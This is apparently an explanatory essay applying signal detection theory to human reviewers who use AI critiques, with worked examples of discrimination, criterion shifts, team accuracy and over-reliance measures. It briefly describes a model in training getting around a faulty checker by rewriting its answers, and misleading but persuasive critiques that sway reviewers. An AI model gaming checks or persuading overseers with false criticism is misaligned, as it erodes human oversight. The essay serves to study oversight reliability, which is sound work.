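# Whether AI critiques help reviewers discriminate better or only flag more

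## The two ways a reviewer can come to catch more errors

An AI critique is an AI-written description of possible faults in a piece of work, such as a summary, a computer program or a scientific paper. Reviewers who see critiques usually report more errors than those who work alone. In an early OpenAI experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find fault with model-written summaries. Unaided reviewers criticised 54 of every 100 summaries, and reviewers who could see AI critiques criticised 78. The extra 24 may be flawed summaries that the unaided reviewers missed, or sound summaries that reviewers marked down because a critique sounded convincing. The researchers acknowledged that such counts could not separate a valid criticism of a poor answer from "a misleading critique of a valid answer".

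A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling flawed work from sound work, or by objecting on less evidence. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately.

### Why people review with AI help

AI developers depend on human judgments to train and check their models. In training, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers they rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that once a model's work exceeds the raters' abilities, their feedback can reward answers that merely look good. The problem already appears in ordinary fact-checking. On sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, online raters working alone were right 75 per cent of the time, while an AI rater was right 88 per cent of the time.

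Critiques are one proposed remedy. Saunders and colleagues reason that checking a criticism should be easier than finding the flaw, just as confirming a bug in a program is easier than hunting for it. A reviewer who is told that line 40 divides by zero can go and read line 40. The remedy depends largely on this assumption, because a reviewer who cannot check the critique learns only that an AI objected. That is a reason for suspicion, but it is very little help in deciding whether the suspicion is right.

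### Four outcomes

Any verdict on a piece of work has one of four outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **The work is flawed** | Hit | Miss |
| **The work is sound** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. The rates of misses and correct passes follow from these two, so together they describe the reviewer's performance completely. The 54 and 78 per cent above are each a blend of the two rates, with weights that depend on prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are flawed.

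### Discrimination and criterion

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard account for psychologists. In this account, each item gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is. Flawed items look worse on average, but a subtle error may look harmless, and a correct but unusual argument may look like a blunder. On a scale from "looks fine" to "looks wrong", the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with the sound items on the left and the flawed items on the right. The reviewer places a line somewhere on the scale and flags everything to the right of it.

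Discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Moving the line to the left flags more flawed items but also more sound ones. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the curves overlap less.

Both quantities follow from the two rates:

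d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) is 0; z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The z of the hit rate is the distance from the line to the peak of the flawed curve, and the z of the false-alarm rate is the distance from the line to the peak of the sound curve. Subtracting the second distance from the first cancels the position of the line and leaves d′, the gap between the peaks. Averaging the two distances and reversing the sign gives c, the position of the line. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell flawed from sound. A reviewer with a c of 0 favours neither verdict, and one with a negative c is readier to flag.

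An invented example can reproduce the 54 and the 78. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are flawed and 40 are sound, and the unaided reviewer flags 42 of the flawed ones and 12 of the sound ones.

| Reviewer | Hits (of 60) | False alarms (of 40) | Total flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 42 (70%) | 12 (30%) | 54 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Lower criterion | 54 (90%) | 24 (60%) | 78 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
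| Better discrimination | 54 (90%) | 4 (10%) | 58 | 2.56 | 0 |

The reviewer with the lower criterion goes from 54 flags to 78 with practically no change in d′, and half of the 24 new flags are on sound answers. The reviewer with better discrimination also catches 54 flawed answers, but raises a third as many false alarms as the unaided reviewer. A study that counted only the errors caught would score these two reviewers the same. This does not show that the OpenAI reviewers merely lowered their criterion. If 80 or more of every 100 summaries had something wrong, nearly all of the 78 flags could be hits.

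Overall accuracy is not a reliable guide either, because the effect of lowering the criterion depends on how many answers are flawed. In the example, lowering it leaves accuracy at 70 correct verdicts in 100. With 80 flawed answers in the batch, the same change in the two rates would raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, and with 20 it would reduce accuracy to 50 per cent.

Two recent studies each come close to showing one kind of change. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course on spotting AI-generated images. The training material held 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, so the course could have just made the analysts more willing to call any image fake. Their discrimination (d′) rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while their criterion (c) moved by −0.12, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Most of the gain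 appears to come from better discrimination, although the result does not rule out a modest shift in criterion.

The other study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), used five language models as the reviewers. They accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, half of them wrong, and the study varied how much the recommending assistant wrote about its own checking. When the evidence carried no labels linking each customer review to a restaurant, a detailed account of the checking raised the false-alarm rate from 39 to 60 per cent. The hit rate had almost no room to rise and went from 99 to 100 per cent. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 even though d′, which measures the ability to discriminate, rose from 2.42 to 2.66, while c went from −0.94 to −1.59. The d′ figures are less reliable than the false-alarm rates. Since z(1) is infinite, a perfect hit rate needs a statistical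 correction before d′ can be calculated, and when the hit rate is this close to 100 per cent, a handful of misses changes z a lot.

### The ROC curve

Each position of the line gives one pair of rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every position produces the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal engineering). The curve climbs from the bottom left corner, where the reviewer flags nothing, to the top right, where the reviewer flags everything. Changing the criterion moves the reviewer along the curve, while better discrimination moves the reviewer to a higher curve.

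The area under the curve (AUC) thus measures discrimination independently of where the reviewer draws the line. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. If a reviewer with an AUC of 0.75 were shown one flawed and one sound item side by side, they would pick out the flawed one three times in four. In the invented example, the unaided reviewer and the one with the lower criterion both have an AUC of about 0.77, while the better discriminator has an AUC of 0.97.

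Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a medical illustration. A radiologist who acts on any mammogram with at least a 5 per cent probability of cancer might catch 80 per cent of cancers and raise a false alarm for 20 per cent of healthy women. Acting at 2 per cent might catch 95 per cent of cancers, with false alarms for 50 per cent of healthy women. The formula gives a d′ of 1.68 for the first threshold and 1.64 for the second, so the radiologist has moved along practically the same curve. This inference assumes that both bell curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this assumption can be tested with graded confidence ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts.

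### Words that change meaning between fields

"Sensitivity" means the hit rate in medicine, but in signal detection theory it means d′, a measure of discrimination. Medicine pairs it with "specificity", which is one minus the false-alarm rate. If a medical paper reports that an aid raised readers' sensitivity, the readers may only have become more willing to flag cases. In a psychology journal, the same sentence would mean that they could tell the cases apart better. Machine-learning researchers call the hit rate "recall". Using the terms "hit rate" and "discrimination" avoids this ambiguity.

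The terms "strict" and "lenient" can also mislead. Swets and colleagues call a threshold lenient when little evidence is enough for a positive decision, but in everyday speech, a reviewer who fails work on little evidence is strict.

Some other terms come from research on people working with machines. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious places on a medical image for a human reader. It predates AI critiques and has a long record in mammography. Automation bias means following an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, so that the person repeats the aid's false alerts and misses what it fails to flag. A reviewer over-relies on an aid when they do worse with it than without it on items where the aid is wrong, and under-relies on it when they fail to benefit on items where it is right. Over-reliance and under-reliance sort a reviewer's errors by whether the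 aid was right, whereas d′ and c sort them by whether the work was sound, and a full account of an aid needs both.

### Why the difference matters

If critiques only lower reviewers' criterion for flagging an error, a manager could get the same effect by telling reviewers to flag anything doubtful, without buying or building an AI critic. Jury research that Stanislaw and Todorov cite found that the way a judge explains reasonable doubt changes jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. The right remedy also depends on whether reviewers' criterion or their ability has changed. Factory inspectors tend to find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has drifted, and the remedies that work for drift would fail if the inspectors were losing the ability to see the faults.

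If a test counts only hits, a reviewer who just flags more can look more skilled. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who design examinations of how well people work with AI, observe in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test scored this way rewards suspicion. They therefore place true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors and require candidates to leave the true statements unflagged.

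False alarms make reviewers recheck sound work, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. They can also harm AI training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, a checker marks each one, and training makes the approved kinds of answer more likely, so a false alarm pushes the model away from a correct answer. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), on training models for mathematics and code, mixed in programming problems whose tests could fail correct solutions. Performance suffered, and the developers suspect that training had steered the model away from correct algorithms it later needed.

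Other experiments suggest that missed errors do more harm in training than false alarms. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic using faulty checkers. When a checker consistently rejected certain correct answers, the models learned more slowly but reached about the same level. When a checker consistently accepted certain wrong answers, learning could stall or collapse. The milder effect of false alarms may be partly due to the set-up. One of the checkers rejected answers in a particular format, so the model could get around it by writing the same answer differently. A model can't do this when the tests reject the correct algorithm itself, which may be why false alarms did more harm in the programming experiment.

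Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that models tolerate wrong marks in both directions fairly well. They reversed all the marks on a random share of training problems. When that share was 20 per cent or less, average performance stayed within one percentage point of clean training, though the margins of error allow for larger losses. At 40 per cent and above, performance dropped substantially. Random reversals are a mild test, however, because a model can learn from consistent errors, such as those of reviewers who fall for the same kind of misleading critique every time.

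A lower criterion can still be worthwhile. According to Swets and colleagues, the best threshold depends on how common the condition is and on how much good or harm right and wrong decisions do. In the invented batch of 60 flawed and 40 sound answers, lowering the criterion adds 12 hits and 12 false alarms, so it is worthwhile whenever a miss is more harmful than a false alarm. If only 10 of the 100 answers were flawed, the same shift would add 2 hits and 27 false alarms, and a miss would have to be over 13 times as harmful as a false alarm. Chen and colleagues put the break-even ratio for their suspicious AI reviewers at about 15 to 1, even when half of the recommendations were wrong, because those reviewers had so few misses left to prevent.

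The trade-off is even more lopsided in screening. If 5 in every 1,000 women had cancer, and the radiologist lowered the threshold from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, he or she would find, on average, less than one more cancer per 1,000 women and raise false alarms for about 300 more healthy women. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how one weighs a late diagnosis against needless tests.

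## What signal detection theory predicts for a reviewer with an imperfect aid

Signal detection theory treats a reviewer and an AI aid as two detectors, each making a noisy estimate of how wrong the same item is. How well they can do together depends on how good each one is and on whether they make errors on the same items.

### The best possible combination

Suppose the aid passes on its whole impression as a number, and not just a yes or a no. The best the reviewer can do is to take a weighted average of the two impressions, with more weight on the better detector. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call this optimal weighting. If the noise in one impression is independent of the noise in the other, the team's discrimination is

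d′ team = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

Averaging the evidence from two detectors, each with a d′ of 1.5 and independent noise, gives a combined d′ of 2.12. The distance between the means of the signal and noise distributions stays the same, but the noise partly cancels and its standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, so the distributions overlap less. With a neutral criterion, the hit rate rises from 77 to 86 per cent and the false-alarm rate falls from 23 to 14 per cent.

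Noise that both detectors share does not cancel. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors of impression. It is 0 if one detector's error is no guide to the other's, and 1 if they misjudge every item in the same way. For two detectors, the formula that Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives for teams of any size comes to

d′ team = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

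Two detectors that each have a d′ of 1.5 reach a combined d′ of only 1.73 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.58 when the correlation is 0.8. A critic that is as good as the reviewer therefore adds very little if it tends to make the same mistakes.

The formula has an awkward consequence for people who supervise strong AI systems. Take a critic with a d′ of 2.5 and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5. If their errors are independent, the team reaches 2.92 and the reviewer is well worth having. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the team reaches 2.5, exactly what the critic achieves alone. In general, the weaker partner adds nothing once the correlation equals the ratio of the two d′ values. (Beyond that point the formula's team improves again, but only by giving the weaker partner's opinion a negative weight, which is not something a review process is likely to do.)

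*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) used a model based on signal detection theory to predict the accuracy of human-AI teams on two sets of images. Its predictions were off by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points.

### Do people and AI make the same mistakes?

Human and AI errors often coincide, though how often depends heavily on the task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. Their errors correlated at 0.96 on a set of questions about future events and at 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. The first figure probably overstates the problem for reviewers, because forecasters are all wrong together when an event surprises everyone, whereas a flaw in a piece of work is already present for a reviewer to find.

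Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that asked the model to correct for human errors or to reason differently from people. Only the prompt that asked for contrarian reasoning made the correlation negative, and only on the social science results, where it also made the model's forecasts less accurate. Telling a critic to look for what people miss may therefore not be enough to make it do so.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, offer evidence closer to review. They reanalysed ten datasets in which people and an AI judged items such as skin lesions, possible deepfakes and hotel reviews. Whenever one person and the AI disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. The second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong. People tended to misjudge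 the same items as the AI, even when they had not seen its answer.

Adding a second AI critic has the same problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of AI overseers. This figure comes from yes-or-no verdicts, so it understates the formula's ρ, which would be roughly 0.4 or more if the underlying impressions follow bell curves. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove the blind spot.

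Shared errors also make agreement between a reviewer and an aid weaker evidence than it appears. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people. The probability of disease is 6.5 per cent after one positive verdict and 83.1 per cent after two independent ones. But if the AI merely repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, its verdict adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5 per cent. A doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will be far too confident. The paper proves that, for a person who makes this mistake, an informative aid can be worse than none.

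Reviewers are more likely to make this mistake when several critics agree. In Sorkin's experiments, people gave somewhat too much weight to sources that agreed with one another, even when those sources were no more informative than sources that agreed less.

In all these calculations, the reviewer knows how good the aid is, but nobody may know this when the model is new or the kind of work is unfamiliar. Byun and Wilder show that the reviewer can then be sure of gaining only if the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, or if the overlap is small relative to the aid's guaranteed quality and the reviewer's own uncertainty.

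### Adjusting the criterion to the aid

Many aids either raise an alert or stay silent, without giving a number. In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent-criterion model, which became the usual account of how people use such aids. As Bartlett and McCarley explain it, the reviewer gets the aid's verdict first, then lowers the criterion after an alert or raises it after silence. The reviewer's own impression of the item is no clearer than before.

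The ideal size of the shift depends on the likelihood ratio of the alert, which is the aid's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. The reviewer should lower the criterion by

ln(likelihood ratio) / d′

where d′ is the reviewer's own. For silence, the likelihood ratio is the aid's miss rate divided by its rate of correct passes. This is below 1 for any useful aid, so the logarithm is negative and the criterion goes up.

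Because the formula divides by d′, reviewers who discriminate less well should shift their criterion more. After an alert with a likelihood ratio of 3, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 should lower the criterion by 0.37, and one with a d′ of 0.5 should lower it by 2.2. If half the items are flawed and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the second reviewer will then follow nearly every alert. This is the best use that reviewer can make of the aid, though it may look like blind trust.

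In a worked example, a reviewer has a d′ of 1.5, half the items are flawed, and a miss does as much harm as a false alarm. The aid alerts on 90 per cent of flawed items and 30 per cent of sound ones. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the reviewer's criterion should move from 0 to −0.73. The absence of an alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, so the criterion should move from 0 to 1.30.

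| | Share of flawed items | Share of sound items | Reviewer's criterion | Reviewer's hit rate | Reviewer's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After an alert** | 90% | 30% | −0.73 | 93.1% | 49.3% |
| **After silence** | 10% | 70% | 1.30 | 29.2% | 2.0% |

The team's rates are a mixture of the two rows, by formulas set out in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement on aided detection:

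Team hit rate = 0.9 × 93.1% + 0.1 × 29.2% = 86.7%

Team false-alarm rate = 0.3 × 49.3% + 0.7 × 2.0% = 16.2%

The team has a d′ of 2.10, compared with 1.5 for the reviewer and 1.81 for the aid. It catches more flawed items than the reviewer alone and raises fewer false alarms. The next table compares this result with less careful ways of using the same aid. Bartlett and McCarley discuss two of these, flagging every item that either the reviewer or the aid flags and tossing a coin whenever the two disagree.

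| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 77% | 23% | 1.50 | 0 | 77% |
| Aid alone | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 80% |
| Use alerts and silence | 87% | 16% | 2.10 | −0.06 | 85% |
| Use alerts, ignore silence | 92% | 31% | 1.88 | −0.43 | 80% |
| Flag if either objects | 98% | 46% | 2.11 | −0.95 | 76% |
| Toss a coin on disagreement | 84% | 26% | 1.61 | −0.17 | 79% |

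A reviewer can easily forget that the absence of an alert is also evidence, because a missing alert draws no attention. Such a reviewer becomes more suspicious after an alert but otherwise keeps the usual criterion. This catches 92 per cent of flawed items, compared with 87 per cent under the ideal strategy, but nearly doubles the false alarms. It is still better than being more suspicious of every item, since a reviewer without the aid would have to flag 45 per cent of sound items to catch 92 per cent of flawed ones.

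Flagging whatever either party objects to is worse still. When misses and false alarms are equally bad, this strategy is slightly less accurate than the reviewer alone, even though its d′ is as high as the ideal strategy's. A high team d′ therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a criterion this low produces enough false alarms to cancel the benefit of better discrimination.

The best threshold for the aid depends on how the reviewer uses it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the aid its own best balance of hits and false alarms, does not give the best performance for person and machine together. In the example, if the reviewer ignores the absence of an alert, an aid tuned for its own best accuracy is right 82 per cent of the time, and the team is right 81.5 per cent of the time. With a stricter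 threshold, at which the aid alerts on 70 per cent of flawed items and 10 per cent of sound ones, the aid alone is right only 80 per cent of the time, but the team is right 82.2 per cent of the time. The team's gain is small, but a test of the aid alone would favour the first threshold.

Reducing the aid's impression to a yes or a no also loses information. If the reviewer sees the full impression, the first formula gives a d′ of 2.35. If the reviewer sees only a yes or a no from an equally able aid with the best possible threshold, an approximation in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives a d′ of about 2.17.

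Two of the model's assumptions make these figures optimistic. The first is that the reviewer's errors are independent of the aid's. If both tend to miss the same kinds of flaws, the flawed items that the aid doesn't flag are also the ones that look most harmless to the reviewer, and the raised criterion lets even more of them through. The second is that reviewers shift their criterion by the right amount, but laboratory studies find that they usually shift it too little.

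### Asking about the reviewer and the team separately

In the worked example, the reviewer does not get better at seeing flaws. The reviewer's d′ is 1.5 both among items with an alert and among items without one, and only the criterion differs. Pooling all the verdicts gives a d′ of 2.10, entirely because the reviewer shifts the criterion in response to alerts, which are more common on flawed items. A researcher who pools the verdicts may therefore wrongly conclude that the aid taught the reviewer to see flaws better.

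Whether an aid improves discrimination or only lowers the criterion thus has to be answered separately for the person and for the team. An employer who wants fewer faulty products may care only about the team. The person's own discrimination matters if the aid might fail, or if the review is meant to be an independent check on the AI.

To learn about the reviewer, a researcher can sort the verdicts by whether the aid raised an alert and calculate d′ and c within each group. Bartlett and McCarley caution that a difference in c between the groups proves little by itself, because any strategy of tending to agree with the aid produces one. The within-group d′ can help tell such strategies apart. For example, a reviewer who settles disagreements with the aid by tossing a coin has a criterion of about −0.75 after an alert and 0.75 when there is no alert, which looks like a contingent criterion.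 But this reviewer's d′ within each group is 0.92, far below the 1.5 achieved without the aid, because each coin toss discards the reviewer's own evidence. A within-group d′ above the unaided level would suggest that the aid has made the flaws easier to see.

### When nearly everything gets an alert

An alert is informative only if it is more common on flawed items than on sound ones. If an aid alerts on 98 per cent of flawed items and 95 per cent of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.03 and the reviewer in the example should lower the criterion by just 0.02. If the aid alerts on everything, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the reviewer should leave the criterion unchanged.

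AI critics can easily make reviewers flag more without helping them discriminate. In the 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the critique task made the model produce a criticism even when the answer was perfect, so the mere existence of a critique was no evidence of a flaw. A reviewer who still lowers the criterion to −0.73 each time one appears will flag 93 per cent of flawed items and 49 per cent of sound ones. If half the items are flawed, accuracy falls from 77 to 72 per cent, while d′ stays at 1.5 with or without the critic.

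The same model could also estimate how likely an answer was to contain a flaw. Showing the reviewer this score, or using it to decide which critiques to show, restores the difference between an alert and no alert.

### What a written critique adds to an alert

A bare alert can change how suspicious the reviewer is, but it doesn't show where the flaw is or why it is a flaw. A critique can direct the reviewer to a paragraph they had skimmed and give them a specific claim about it to test. If the test works, the reviewer has new evidence, and their own discrimination has improved for that item. A critic that objects to everything can therefore still be useful, because its specific claims can give the reviewer information.

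All this assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and Saunders and colleagues built some of their artificial tasks to satisfy that assumption. One task was to assign true or false to variables so that every clause in a long logical formula was true. Checking an answer normally requires going through all the clauses, but a reviewer can check the critique "this clause is false" by looking only at the few variables in that clause. Similarly, in the addition task, a critique named one wrong digit and gave the correct one.

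Many real critiques are harder to check. A reviewer may have to read the whole source to decide whether a summary leaves out the most important point. If a critique of a proof rests on an unfamiliar theorem, the reviewer may have to take the theorem on trust. In such cases the critique works like an alert with an explanation attached, and the explanation may persuade the reviewer whether or not it is true.

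A simple hypothetical model shows how much depends on how well the reviewer checks the AI's criticisms. Suppose an AI criticises every item, and its criticisms are correct for 80 per cent of flawed items and always wrong for sound ones. The reviewer flags an item if the criticism seems correct, and recognises 95 per cent of correct criticisms. Only the share of false criticisms that the reviewer believes is left to vary.

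| False criticisms believed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 10% | 2.05 |
| 27% | 81% | 27% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 86% | 50% | 1.08 |

If checking is easy and the reviewer believes only 10 per cent of false criticisms, the hit rate about matches the unaided reviewer's in the earlier example, but false alarms fall from 23 to 10 per cent. As false criticisms become more persuasive, the hit rate rises and discrimination gets worse. A reviewer who believes 27 per cent of them does no better than someone with a d′ of 1.5 and no critic, and one who believes 50 per cent does considerably worse. The extra hits are flawed items that the reviewer flagged for the wrong reason, and in the last row such items make up 10 of every 86 hits.

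Checking a critique is thus a detection task, in which the reviewer has to tell true claims from false ones. Berger and colleagues apply signal detection theory to AI advice in this way. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4. Across 16 conditions with explanations from the AI, Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Peh and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

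This is indirect evidence about modern critics, because the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed date from 2019 to 2024, and several of the explanations were heatmaps, highlighted words or similar examples, which offer little to check. A current model can write an argument with a quotation and a line number, though the line number helps only if the reviewer looks it up. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also concludes that fluent prose and citations can hide factual errors from the people who evaluate a model's answers.

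### Where the criterion should be

Peh and colleagues give the standard rule for fitting the criterion to prevalence and costs. The reviewer should flag an item when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one, where

β* = (share of sound items / share of flawed items) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

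With two equally wide bell curves, this puts the best criterion at c* = ln(β*) / d′.

If half the items are flawed and a miss matters as much as a false alarm, β* is 1 and the best criterion is 0. If only 10 per cent are flawed, β* is 9, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 should use a criterion of 1.46. If half are flawed but a miss matters four times as much as a false alarm, the same reviewer's best criterion is −0.92. The reviewer will then catch 95 per cent of flawed items and also flag 57 per cent of sound ones. This is the right policy when misses matter that much more, even though so many false alarms can look like incompetence.

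The contingent-criterion model applies the same rule but uses a different prevalence for items with an alert and items without one. In the worked example, an alert raises the probability of a flaw from 50 to 75 per cent, and silence lowers it to 12.5 per cent. When flaws are rare, the same alert should not make the reviewer very suspicious. If 10 per cent of items are flawed, only 25 per cent of those with an alert are, and the best criterion after an alert is 0.73, which still favours not flagging. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal reviewer would flag fewer than one in five of the items with an alert.

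A pure shift in criterion is the right response when the reviewer's current criterion does not suit the prevalence of flaws or the seriousness of each kind of error. Suppose a reviewer is used to batches in which 10 per cent of items are flawed and then gets one in which half are. At the old criterion of 1.46, the reviewer catches only 24 per cent of the flawed items and judges 61 per cent of all items correctly. Moving the criterion to 0 raises both figures to 77 per cent, with no change in discrimination. But if the criterion already suits the batch, flagging more items overall can only make the results worse.

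## How studies measure discrimination, threshold shifts and over-reliance

A study of aided review can record whether each item is flawed, whether the aid raised an alert, and whether the reviewer flagged it. These three yes-or-no facts sort the items into eight groups, and most measures of how people use an aid are ratios of the counts in those groups.

### The eight counts

In a hypothetical study, reviewers judge 200 items, half of them flawed, with the help of an AI aid. The aid alerts on 80 of the 100 flawed items and 20 of the 100 sound ones. A second group judges the same items without seeing the aid's verdicts. The researchers recorded those verdicts, so they can sort both groups' answers by whether the aid alerted on the item.

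| Item | Aid | Number of items | With aid: flagged | With aid: passed | Without aid: flagged | Without aid: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Alert | 80 | 72 | 8 | 56 | 24 |
| Flawed | Silent | 20 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Sound | Alert | 20 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Sound | Silent | 80 | 24 | 56 | 24 | 56 |

Studies calculate the usual measures from these counts. An error of commission occurs when the reviewer accepts a false alert, and an error of omission occurs when both the aid and the reviewer miss a flaw.

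| Measure | Calculation with aid | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | (72 + 12) / 100 | 84% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | (14 + 24) / 100 | 38% | 30% |
| d′ | z(0.84) − z(0.38) | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| c | −½ [z(0.84) + z(0.38)] | −0.34 | 0 |
| Errors of commission | 14 / 20 | 70% | 30% |
| Errors of omission | 8 / 20 | 40% | 30% |
| Errors where the aid is wrong | (8 + 14) / 40 | 55% | 30% |
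| Errors where the aid is right | (8 + 24) / 160 | 20% | 30% |
| Agreement with the aid | (72 + 8 + 14 + 56) / 200 | 75% | 62% |

The aid has improved discrimination and also lowered the threshold for flagging. Over-reliance is the rise in errors from 30 to 55 per cent where the aid is wrong. Where the aid is right, errors fall from 30 to 20 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent are a sign of under-reliance.

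Studies can easily leave out the last column, but several of these figures are misleading without it. Reviewers agree with the aid on 62 per cent of items without seeing its verdicts, so an agreement rate of 75 per cent doesn't mean that they followed the aid on 75 per cent of items. They would also have flagged 30 per cent of the items it wrongly flagged on their own.

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, but Raees and Papangelis note that this rate does not show whether people were right to agree.

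### The same over-reliance with opposite effects

The effect of over-reliance on the whole review depends on how many items the aid gets wrong. Suppose the same reviewers get a weaker aid, which alerts on 60 of the 100 flawed items and 40 of the sound ones, and they respond exactly as before. They flag 90 per cent of flawed items after an alert and 60 per cent without one. They flag 70 per cent of sound items after an alert and 30 per cent without one.

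| | No aid | Strong aid | Weak aid | Strong aid, reviewers who respond mainly to silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors where the aid is wrong | 30% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Errors where the aid is right | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Hit rate | 70% | 84% | 78% | 62% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.30 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| c | 0 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.34 |

Reviewers over-rely equally on both aids. With either one, they lose 25 percentage points of accuracy where the aid is wrong and gain 10 where it is right, so their overall accuracy improves only if the aid is right on more than about 71 per cent of items. Yet the strong aid raises d′ from 1.05 to 1.30, while the weak one lowers it to 0.87.

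The last column shows why studies need to sort items by whether they were flawed, not just by whether the aid was right. An over-reliance score combines the error of trusting a false alert, which leads reviewers to flag too much, with that of trusting the aid when it misses a flaw, which leads them to flag too little. The reviewers in the last column have the same over-reliance and the same d′ as the first group with the strong aid, but the aid has made them less willing to flag anything. A study that reported only over-reliance and under-reliance could not tell the two groups apart.

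### Asking for a judgment before the advice

A reviewer who is right after seeing correct advice may have followed it or may have thought so all along. To tell these cases apart, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask for a verdict, show the advice and then ask for a final verdict. They leave out items where the first verdict and the advice agree, since there is no way to observe reliance on those. Two ratios describe the rest:

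Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first verdicts corrected after right advice / all wrong first verdicts followed by right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first verdicts kept after wrong advice / all right first verdicts followed by wrong advice

Suppose the reviewers with the strong aid had first given the verdicts in the "without aid" columns, and that nobody abandoned a verdict the aid confirmed. They were wrong on 48 items where the aid was right and corrected 16 of them, so RAIR is 33 per cent. They were right on 28 items where the aid was wrong and kept 18 of those verdicts, so RSR is 64 per cent. They therefore switched to wrong advice 36 per cent of the time, slightly more often than to right advice. They could not tell good advice from bad, but their d′ for flaws still rose because the aid was right more often than they were.

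A model by Berger and colleagues makes the same point in terms of accuracy. If a person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are independent, then

Accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

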